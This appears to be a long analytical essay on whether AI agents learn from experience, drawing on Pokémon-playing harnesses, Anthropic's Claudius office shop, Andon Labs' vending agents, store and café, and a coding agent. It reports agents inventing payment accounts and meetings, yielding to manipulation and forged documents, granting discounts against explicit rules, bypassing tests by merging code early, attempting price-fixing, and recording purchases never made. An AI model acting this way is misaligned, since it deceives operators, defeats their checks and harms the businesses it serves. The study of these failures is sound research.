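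On the stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang says his interventions improve Gemini's general reasoning and decision-making. He says he gave no walkthroughs or direct instructions for areas such as Mt. Moon, and he asks people not to treat the stream as a benchmark. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (April 2025) compares his harness with Claude's. Neither model read the screen well, but Gemini had more detailed labels and a text version of the map. When a Reddit user asked Zhang why Gemini was doing so much better than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

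The model mattered as well. In Zhang's harness, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find paths simpler than those 2.5 Pro found. Zhang later raced 2.5 Pro against Gemini 3 Pro in Pokémon Crystal, a sequel with 16 badges. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, 3 Pro won all 16 and beat the game's hidden last opponent, while 2.5 Pro won four. Gemini has also won with weaker harnesses than the one Zhang built for Blue. *Continual Harness*, by Karten, Zhang and colleagues, lists Crystal and a hard version of the fan-made Yellow Legacy among the games Gemini has cleared.

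OpenAI's models have sped up too. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 finished the game in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for the earlier o3. GPT-5.1 finished Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, about a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's time. But GPT and Gemini used different harnesses, and a step can include a different number of button presses in each. Nobody has run all the models through a full game on one harness, because the tests would be expensive and the main developers each had free use of only one company's models.

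Researchers have started to let agents do the developer's part of the work. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that improves its own harness, whereas earlier methods relied on human engineers or a stronger agent. *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton thesis, reports 24-hour runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro built its own harness while playing. These harnesses matched or beat an expert's for about the first 80% of the benchmark. Reusing a harness from an earlier run made early progress up to 20% faster, but the agent did worse in the harder parts if the harness could no longer change. This is learning from experience with fixed weights, although a gain of at most 20% is small compared with the difference between Gemini's two runs of Blue.

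### Several models on one harness

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the effects of the model from those of the harness. They describe each system by its model and five features of its harness: the information it gives the agent about the game, its tools, how it handles memory, the feedback it gives, and whether the model has had extra training. They ran five leading models on the same harness, then tried other harnesses with the same models. They also held a competition in 2025. The task was to play Pokémon Emerald until the agent beat the first gym leader, which takes thousands of steps.

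Without a harness, the models made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. They did better with harnesses designed for coding, such as Claude Code, but lost track of where they were in the game. This happened even to models that succeeded in the organisers' own harness, which could find paths, look up information about the game and call separate agents for battles and puzzles.

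| Player | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Winning entry, with networks trained on the game | 40 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry that relied on a language model throughout | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

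Differences between models on the same harness were large, so the harness can't fully explain slow play. But these times also depend on how fast a model produces text, because the game kept running while the agent reasoned. One entry finished in 649 steps, against 1,608 for the winner, but ranked fifth by time.

Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest with the same harness, which is a reason for caution about most of the other comparisons in this section. Gemini's two runs of Blue differed by a factor of two in hours and about three in steps. A difference of that size could in principle be chance, although Zhang's changes make this unlikely.

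The winning entry had learned the most from practice. Its makers had a language model divide the route into parts and write a script for each. They trained neural networks to imitate the scripts, then improved the networks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. This training stored the lessons in the networks' weights before the run that counted, so the entry is evidence that practice helps, but not that an agent can learn during a run.

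### Knowing the game already

Unlike poor vision or a weak harness, knowledge of the game from training can make an agent that learns badly look like one that learns well. To find out whether this has happened, researchers have to run the same model and harness on a game that the model can't have read about.

Hu found signs in the FireRed run that Fable 5 already knew the game. The prompt told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games, but it wrote "Oak's Parcel" in its notes 141 turns before the game mentioned the item. It also recognised an opponent from his opening line and tried to remember his team. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026), which covers a later test, found that Fable 5 knew the story of Pokémon Sapphire in similar detail. It won its first badge in about 1,110 turns. Hu attributes this mainly to changes in the harness that allowed freer notes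 and longer sequences of buttons.

Hu then ran Fable 5 for 2,000 turns on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game released in January 2026 that is unlikely to have been in its training data. *The Brave Wanderer* (Hu, 2026) compares this run with the FireRed run, which was the same length.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest point | first badge and part of the next route | middle of the first mission |
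| Time a person would need to get there (Hu's estimate) | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Running time | 6 hours 45 minutes | 8 hours 43 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens the model produced | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

Hu estimates that Fable 5 made about a third as much progress in the unfamiliar game as in the familiar one, while producing 80% more text. It updated its notes almost equally often in both games, so a change in its note-taking habits is an unlikely explanation. However, the number of updates doesn't measure how useful they were.

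The comparison has weaknesses. Hu ran each game once, and the results for Sonnet 4.5 show how much runs can vary. Hu acknowledges that the new game also starts in a maze much harder than FireRed's first town. The counts of "blocked" come from the model's own descriptions because the harness couldn't read the game's memory to check for real collisions. As a better test, Hu proposes rearranging FireRed's map and leaving everything else unchanged.

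Fable 5 did learn during the unfamiliar game. It lost to a fellow recruit, wrote a plan for the rematch, trained its team and won. It worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water, and kept a list of dead ends. But it also lost track of a Pokémon Center. At turn 456 it described a building that looked like one and walked past. At turn 1,570 it noted that a character in a quest was at the Pokémon Center, and near the end of the run it was still guessing where the Center was.

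Hu concludes that the weak point is turning pixels into a map, and that memory is not the problem. The lost Pokémon Center doesn't quite fit this. Fable 5 had recognised the building but had not recorded its position anywhere it could use 1,100 turns later. Still, a useful record would have needed a map to put the building on, and the notes were plain text without coordinates. The two explanations are hard to separate in this case.

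### Planning

Gemini 2.5 Pro could often solve a puzzle when it had all the information in front of it and nothing to remember, which a poor planner should fail to do. In the Team Rocket Hideout, it had trouble with a floor of sliding tiles where the exit looked close but could only be reached by a long detour. Google's researchers saw the same pattern in a maze and in Victory Road. But when the harness gave the Hideout puzzle to a separate copy of the model, with a prompt that asked only for a path, the copy solved it in one attempt.

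Gemini could therefore plan the route but often didn't do so while playing. When its team was low on health, its reasoning focused on healing or escaping, and it failed to use the path-finding tool for long stretches. Viewers of the second run noticed a lapse that wasted more time. After losing in the final battles, Gemini spent hours solving Victory Road again, although it had a move that would have flown it straight back.

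Even the newest models are still slow. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how many frames agents take to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue, which runs at about 60 frames a second. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames (about 45 minutes of game time), GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474, and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435, or 11 minutes. Better planning might close some of this gap, but record-holders have also practised the route many times, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gap comes from planning and how much from learning.

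### Mistakes that lasted

The four explanations account better for how a mistake starts than for how long it lasts. Gemini's mixed-up knowledge explains why it first went looking for tea, but not why it kept looking for many hours in a game that never produced any. Poor sight is not a good explanation either, because the harness described the surroundings in text.

*Gemini 2.5* calls the mechanism "context poisoning". Zhang's harness kept a list of goals in the context, added a summary every 100 turns, and condensed the older summaries every 1,000 turns. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and commented on it. A false statement in the goals, summaries or comments could spread to the others, much as "cleared Mt. Moon" spread through Claude's notes and to its critic. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this often took a very long time to undo. At one point, Gemini planned to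 walk in and out of a house in the hope that a guard outside would move. It also made its whole team faint on purpose to get out of places, as Claude had done.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window holds more than a million tokens, but once its history of the game grew well past 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. Google's researchers call this observation anecdotal. One likely reason is that a language model tends to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a record of forty failed attempts to open a door can lead it to try the door again. If so, keeping more of the history can make an agent less likely to learn from it.

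In two cases an agent returned to a place it had already been, but neither is clear evidence of whether it had learned. In one, Zhang's stream continued after Gemini first won the game, and a viewer reported that Gemini was lost in Mt. Moon, which it had already crossed. The viewer thought Gemini's earlier exploration was making things worse, because the harness's map no longer had unexplored areas to draw it in the right direction. Some of what looked like Gemini's own navigation may have come from the map.

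The other case is Hu's run of Fable 5 on Pokémon Crystal, with the same harness as the FireRed run. Over 763 turns it started the game three times, keeping its notes but not its progress, and failed each time to get across the same early route. It correctly worked out that the ledges there can be crossed in only one direction, and it recorded each gap it tried. Even with these notes, it did no better on the third attempt. But it may never have seen the gap it needed, in which case its notes could not have helped.

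## Lessons stated but not followed by Anthropic's office shopkeeper

When an agent plays Pokémon badly, it is often hard to tell whether it ever had the lesson it failed to use, since it may have misread the screen. The evidence is clearer when an agent runs a shop by text message, because customers can tell it plainly what it is doing wrong and its replies show whether it agrees.

### A month in charge of a fridge

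For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for payment. Staff called the agent Claudius. It chose what to stock and what to charge, and it could search the web, write emails, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk with customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers without Claudius knowing, and its emails never reached anyone outside the experiment.

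The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. When an employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual goods, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to take them.

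Claudius was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, though a six-pack sells online for $15. For a while it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit. It kept selling cans of Coke Zero for $3 even after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff fridge next to them.

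The steepest losses came from metal cubes. An employee half-jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, and colleagues started ordering them too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold many for less than it had paid. These sales cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April, according to Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article *What Is Claude?*. Claudius also honoured discount codes that employees had invented. One code gave a worker 100% off, and another was supposedly for influencers, Lewis-Kraus recalled in Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026).

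Claudius also behaved oddly for two days. On March 31 it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who does not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It said it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After noticing that it was April Fool's Day, Claudius recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never happened, where it had supposedly learned that the whole thing was a prank. It then went back to normal. This false note seems to have helped Claudius out of a false belief, unlike the note "cleared Mt. Moon", which had kept Claude stuck in a cave for days. However, Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or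 ended it.

### An agreement that lasted a few days

Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. One of them questioned this because "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". If all those customers used the discount, the shop would take in 24.75% less than it would at list prices, and would lose money on anything with a profit margin below that. Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

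The employee had worked out the lesson, and Claudius had agreed and drawn up a plan, so poor vision or a confusing map cannot explain the failure. Claudius only had to record the decision, keep it, look it up and apply it. Anthropic does not report whether Claudius wrote the plan in its notes, so the failure could have come at any of these steps.

It is also possible that Claudius had not learned anything. The employee who objected to the discount was a customer too, so Claudius may have agreed in order to please them, then granted the next customer's request for a discount for the same reason. A habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking would produce both the announcement and the reversal, so the announcement is weak evidence that Claudius had taken in the argument. Claudius readily took up the suggestion about advance orders, but following it meant doing more for its customers, while ending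 the discounts would have meant doing less.

### New tools and a chief executive

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It now had software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to set itself reminders. Its inventory always showed what it had paid for each item. It could send payment links to collect money before ordering, though a person still had to approve each purchase. A second agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts and other branded goods. Clothius even made a profit on some of the tungsten cubes, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them.

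The business improved a lot. Weekly losses became rare, and Claudius opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. But Anthropic wrote that Claudius could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

The most elaborate addition was a chief executive, another agent named Seymour Cash. Customers had been cheating Claudius from the start. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, says that one of his team got $200 out of Claudius by saying that it had already promised a discount. Cash was supposed to stop this. It set sales targets, Claudius had to report to it on a separate Slack channel, and the two agents negotiated the prices they would offer.

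After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

A refund costs the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs it only part of that price. Suppose, with invented figures, that every item sells for $10 and that the shop used to grant 100 discounts of 25% and 10 refunds in an average month. The discounts cost it $250 and the refunds $100, for a total of $350. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, the discounts cost $50 and the refunds $300, which is $350 again. The real proportions may have been better or worse, and some refunds must have been for orders that never arrived. But the fall in discounts does not by itself show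 that Cash saved the shop money. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite having Cash as its chief executive.

Cash also made mistakes with its own figures. In one message it reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, then understated the remaining gap by about $64. On some nights Cash and Claudius talked until morning, and staff found them exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped most of this with firmer prompts.

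### Why a checklist worked better than a boss

Anthropic said that making Claudius follow a procedure was among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius's prompt required it to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. In the first phase, it had replied with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, its prices were higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were realistic.

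Cash could not do this job well because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. Claude's critic in the Pokémon harness had the same problem when it confirmed false notes that Claude had written. Cash also had to decide each case on its merits, usually with Claudius arguing for generosity. Under the procedure, Claudius instead had to find out a fact, such as the wholesale price of a tungsten cube, that a customer could not change through persuasion.

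The procedure also came up when it was needed, because a request for a new product set off the check. Claudius did not have to remember that it had once lost money by guessing at a price, or think to open the file where it had written this down. Anthropic compares procedures and checklists to "institutional memory" that helps employees avoid common mistakes. A new cashier who follows a shop's rule about large banknotes benefits from what the shop learned from frauds before the cashier was hired. Claudius was always something like a new cashier, since most of what it had done was no longer in its context window. As in Gemini's second run of Pokémon Blue, people had noticed and recorded the lesson, and the agent only had to apply it.

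A procedure only covers mistakes that someone has foreseen. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, but dropped the plan after another employee told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius accepted one employee's unsupported claim that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", and it ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive.

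Anthropic gives no separate figure for the effect of the procedures. It changed the model, tools, prompts and management in overlapping stages, so the operators relied on their own judgement in ranking procedures highly. They also mention that employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, a change unrelated to the agents.

### What the reporters got

As its own staff lost interest, Anthropic handed Claudius to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where reporters tested the arrangements from both phases. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, led the trial and discussed it in WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). Wilkins gives a fuller account in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Claudius started with $1,000. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without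 asking.

Claudius was firm at first, and told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, took 140 messages to persuade Claudius to hold an economic experiment in which everything would be free for two hours on a Monday. Another member of staff convinced it that charging for goods broke the newspaper's rules, and it cut prices to zero. Others talked it into ordering wine, a live fish, and the PlayStation it had ruled out. Claudius justified the console as marketing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*.

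Seymour Cash then ended the free promotion. Long went back to Claudius with forged documents, which appeared to show that the board had suspended Cash's powers and halted all sales for profit. Wilkins writes that Cash resisted for a while before giving in, while The Decoder reports that both agents accepted the documents without question. In both accounts, everything became free again. The trial ended after three weeks with the shop about $1,000 in debt.

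A persistent customer has an advantage over any shopkeeper because the customer needs to succeed only once. If Claudius refused an unreasonable request 98% of the time, and each attempt were independent, its chance of refusing all 140 attempts would be 0.98¹⁴⁰, or about 6%. To have an even chance of holding out, it would need to refuse 99.5% of the time. Long's attempts were not independent, and building on earlier messages probably helped. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which models increasingly gave way under misleading pressure sustained over several turns.

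Ordinary shopkeepers also don't face 70 people whose job that week is to fool them, so the losses are weak evidence of how Claudius would have done in a quiet office. Long's second success is more relevant to learning. Claudius had already given away stock because of one of the reporter's ideas, and Cash had just corrected this when another of Long's ideas undid the correction. By then, a human shopkeeper would have been very suspicious of anything Long brought in, including documents.

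### A failure to learn or a wish to please

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training Claude to be helpful. Assistants are usually trained in part with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Because people often prefer replies that agree with them, models trained this way tend to agree too much, which researchers call sycophancy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that this tendency could make agents concede too early in negotiations, independently of any weakness in their reasoning.

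If Claudius kept giving discounts because it failed to learn, it should stop when told the lesson, whereas a strong wish to please would lead it to give them anyway. The best evidence on this comes from Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of several companies, with six different models and more than 500 users. One of the agents' common mistakes was giving discounts "while being explicitly instructed not to", so they already had the rule and did not need to learn it from experience.

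In the report's most extreme example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price, and sold another $50,000 of shop credit for $1,000, which it let the customer pay out of the credit. When someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent message estimating that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It still counted the $1,000 as a cash injection. It eventually cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

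A customer's question had got the agent to do the sums. Andon Labs found more generally that a reminder about the profit goal, from its staff or a friendly customer, helped keep an agent on track. The agents could apply the lesson for a while if it had just come up in conversation. A standing instruction worked less well, perhaps because customers' requests kept piling up after it. The Decoder mentions a similar explanation for the newsroom, where very long chats may have overloaded the context window.

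Claudius's refusals also point to training. It turned down requests for dangerous items in the same weeks that it gave in on prices. An agent that could not stick to rules would have given in on both. Developers train models extensively to refuse harmful requests, but Sonnet 3.7 had no comparable training in refusing discounts.

A wish to please does not explain some of Claudius's mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for Irn-Bru, an eager assistant would have ordered it at once, but Claudius missed the opportunity. It also invented a payment account, which pleased nobody, instead of checking the facts. When a customer told it that nobody would buy Coke Zero at $3, it did nothing about this good advice, though acting on it would have pleased the customer.

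Other tricks worked because Claudius lacked information. The employee who claimed that Claudius had already promised a discount exploited its poor memory. An agent that can't see its past conversations cannot easily tell a false claim from a promise it has forgotten, and honouring the claim may even be the decent thing to do. A full record of conversations would have solved this. In another case, the harness showed the agents only users' names, so customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Even an agent with a perfect memory and no wish to please could have been fooled by the copied profile. A human check stopped the purchase.

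Agents also state rules and then break them when there is nobody to please, so it is risky to infer a wish to please from this behaviour alone. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied models moving around simple grid worlds described in text. Information about the situation and about which actions were good could often be found inside the models more reliably than in their behaviour. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), which compares people with agents that try to improve over repeated games, found that the agents accumulated memories and reflections without reliably changing how they played. Some agents stated useful strategic advice but did not turn it into limits on their actions. The shopkeeper's promise to end discount codes was similar, since it did not change what the checkout would accept.

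The two explanations can also both be true, since training can explain why Claudius gave its first discount and a failure to learn can explain why it gave so many more. Plenty of people start a job too eager to please, but they stop after losing money a few times, without being retrained. Claudius began with a strong tendency to please and had no dependable way to correct it through experience.

A controlled test could show how much poor memory and the wish to please each contribute to the discounts. It would use the same model with scripted customers who always make the same requests, and would vary whether the agent has its history of losses and whether its prompt contains a rule against discounts. If the agent gives as many discounts with the history as without it, it has learned nothing from the losses. If the rule stops the discounts, a memory that worked would probably have stopped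 them too. If discounts continue despite the rule, better memory alone is unlikely to help, and the developers need to change the training or take the decision away from the agent. A further version could have the agent set prices with no customer present. If those prices were sensible but the agent lowered them too far when talking to customers, that would suggest the wish to please is the cause.

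Scripted customers matter because real customers' behavior changes. Suppose employees ask for 100 discounts a week in the first phase and Claudius grants half of them. If they get bored and ask for only 20, Claudius will grant 10, and discounts will fall by 80% even though it is as easy to persuade as before. The published 80% fall followed the arrival of Seymour Cash, and nobody knows how much of it was due to boredom. Measuring the share of requests that the agent grants would avoid this problem.

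*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) comes close to such a test, with agents in both roles and no real money. Its results suggest that an attacker gains little by rewording a request, and that more depends on which model is asked to give something up and what data it was fine-tuned on. The fine-tuning in the experiments could remove a model's ability to refuse. That supports the view that giving in is a trained tendency, and training can also reduce it. *Loyal Agents* describes earlier work in which further training made models harder to mislead and also more willing to accept valid corrections, so a firmer shopkeeper need not ignore good advice.

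Newer models seem firmer. In simulated vending businesses, Opus 4.6 was far better at making money than the original Claudius, but it also tried to fix prices with rivals, as Fresh Air reported. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that the office machine had been doing so well after six months that it became a little boring, and that he doubted people could do much better. He spoke at a conference that Lichtenberg (2026) covered for Fortune in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Before the event, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break a newer agent called Vendo. One gave it a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior colleagues and said the journalists' request had official approval, but Vendo refused it. This is a weaker test than Long's forged board documents, because the journalists were asking for things like firearms and marijuana,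 and Claudius had refused dangerous items from the beginning.

With dozens of requests arriving at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

### A coding agent that kept the rules on file

*Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a case in which no customer was asking for a discount. Meiklejohn builds an app for live music fans with Claude, which can save lessons to files and read them at the start of each session. In March 2026, Claude wrote a feature that checked every minute whether a concert should have begun and, if so, marked it as live. The code expected dates in a different format from the one the database software supplied, so every check failed for 24 hours, and the only sign was an error in a log.

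Meiklejohn and Claude patched the feature during a concert. The next day Claude wrote a companion feature to mark concerts as finished, repeated the mistake in it, and removed the patch from the first one. Both were corrected within minutes, but a few days later the first feature was failing again because the correction had left part of the emergency patch in place. Meiklejohn writes in the introduction that the bug happened five times and that Claude saved a note after each failure. In the detailed account, however, the bug happens four times, and Claude had not saved the important lesson of waiting for the automatic tests before adding code to the live version.

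Days later Claude merged another fix without waiting for the tests. When Meiklejohn asked, it did not remember what had happened the last time, because there was no note to read. It then changed the main version of the code directly, apologised, and saved a note against doing so. Here Claude had failed to record a lesson. At other times it seems more to have failed to apply lessons, since new mistakes kept occurring even though Claude can read Meiklejohn's file of standing instructions, which had grown to more than 500 lines. Meiklejohn counts zero occasions when the memory system prevented a mistake, but the true number is probably higher, because a prevented mistake would leave nothing to notice.

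A wish to please cannot be the whole reason agents go back on lessons they have stated. Nobody was haggling with Claude here, yet it repeated errors that someone had already explained to it. It may have wanted to please here too, because Meiklejohn had told it to ship the fix and it chose the quickest way.

Four tests finally covered the date bug by putting a concert into a real database, running the code and checking whether the concert's status changed. Like Claudius's price check, the tests do not depend on the agent remembering anything. But Claude could bypass them because it had permission to merge code before they finished. Meiklejohn responded with another note, telling it never to do that. Removing the permission would have been closer to what Anthropic did when it kept the payment page out of Claudius's reach.

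## Lessons written down but not looked up in an AI-run store and café

Claude could read Meiklejohn's standing instructions at the start of every coding session. But an agent that runs a business for months accumulates more notes than it can reread each day, so most stay in storage until it searches for them. In April 2026 Andon Labs, which had helped run Anthropic's office shop, opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each managed by an agent. The store's agent wrote a rule, forgot it, and searched for it only when a person told it to.

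### Luna's store

Andon Market is a store in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and interviewed job applicants by phone. It watches the shop through security cameras, and customers buy things by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

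When the store opened, SFist (2026) reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that the founders did not expect the store to make much money. The Next Web still named that model in August, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) named Opus 4.8, so Andon Labs may have changed the model.

Because of a memory problem, Luna lost the staff schedule the day after the store opened and emailed every employee asking someone to come in.

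### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone, according to TechFeed's summary of an article from The Decoder. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts and, on one of them, when working alone, opened the store 68 minutes late.

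At that rate, a worker reaches a third late arrival on about the fourth shift. Luna logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. Those six were enough for a warning if at least three were unexcused and fell within the same 30 days, but Luna did not have the rule that tied late arrivals to warnings.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems with the same employee. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then reversed its decision, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" when they were about to leave the store unattended.

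In an August 14 post, Andon Labs wrote that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The text was evidently still in storage, because Andon Labs solved the problem by having Luna search for it. The Star reports that Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that a staff member later told Luna that the employee had already received warnings. Luna first recommended a formal warning, then agreed to dismissal after further prompting. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

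Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, but admitted that it had to remind Luna to act. People also noticed the problem, told Luna where to look, and made the final decision. The commentary on LobsterBlog argues that Luna changed its recommendation only after the manager had made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome.

The change can also be read another way, because Luna's two recommendations came in the order the handbook prescribed, a written warning first and possible dismissal later. If Luna changed its mind because it was told of earlier warnings, it had lost track of both the rule and its own history with the employee. But accounts of those warnings conflict. The Next Web describes months of increasingly serious warnings and extra training, while LobsterBlog says that Andon Labs' own study of the store and the café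 found 27 cases of lateness and no warnings. Perhaps Luna sent reminders that only The Next Web counted as warnings. If none of them was formal, Luna's first recommendation was what its handbook required, and the staff persuaded it not to follow its own rule.

### Eggs, tomatoes and gloves

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April with an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Andon Labs gave Mona a budget of $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café, be friendly, and work out the details itself. Mona arranged electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts with wholesalers. People make the coffee and receive Mona's instructions on Slack. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according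 to Fortune (2026).

Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

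Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the likely cause was Mona's limited context window. Once an old order has left the window, Petersson said, "she completely forgets what she has ordered in the past."

That would make Mona buy things it already had. It fits the surplus bread, and also the gloves and napkins if those totals came from several orders. But a single careless order is just as possible. Gloves usually come in boxes of 100, so 3,000 is only 30 boxes. In San Francisco, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom, then put the 999 spares on sale.

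Forgotten orders can't explain why Mona bought eggs in the first week without considering what the kitchen could cook, or why it bought canned tomatoes. It switched to canned because it remembered that fresh tomatoes had gone bad. That is learning from experience in the sense used here, although Mona drew a poor conclusion.

### Why a stored rule stays unread

When a manager sees an employee come in late, the rule about lateness tends to come to mind automatically. Even a manager who has forgotten the details may remember that there was a rule, and so know to check the handbook.

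An agent's stored notes have no effect until they are back in its context window. If an employee writes, "Sorry, running 20 minutes late," the natural response is a friendly reply. To search for the attendance policy instead, the model has to suppose that one exists, and once the handbook has left the window, nothing there indicates that it does.

Luna had some cue to look up its lateness rules. Language models learn in training that shops usually have such rules, so Luna could have guessed that it had written some. It is harder for an agent to tell when to look up facts specific to one business. For example, an agent ordering eggs for a café has little reason to search its notes for "stove".

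Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a smaller case from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Luna keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. Even if Luna had saved a note about this, the cover would still look like a coaster in a new photograph, and nothing there would hint that the note existed.

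Telling the agent to search its notes before every decision may not solve the problem. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent says that it makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, schedules and more. For each one it would have to guess what a relevant note might be about, and most searches would find nothing useful. An agent can also easily neglect general instructions to use stored notes, as Saha's did.

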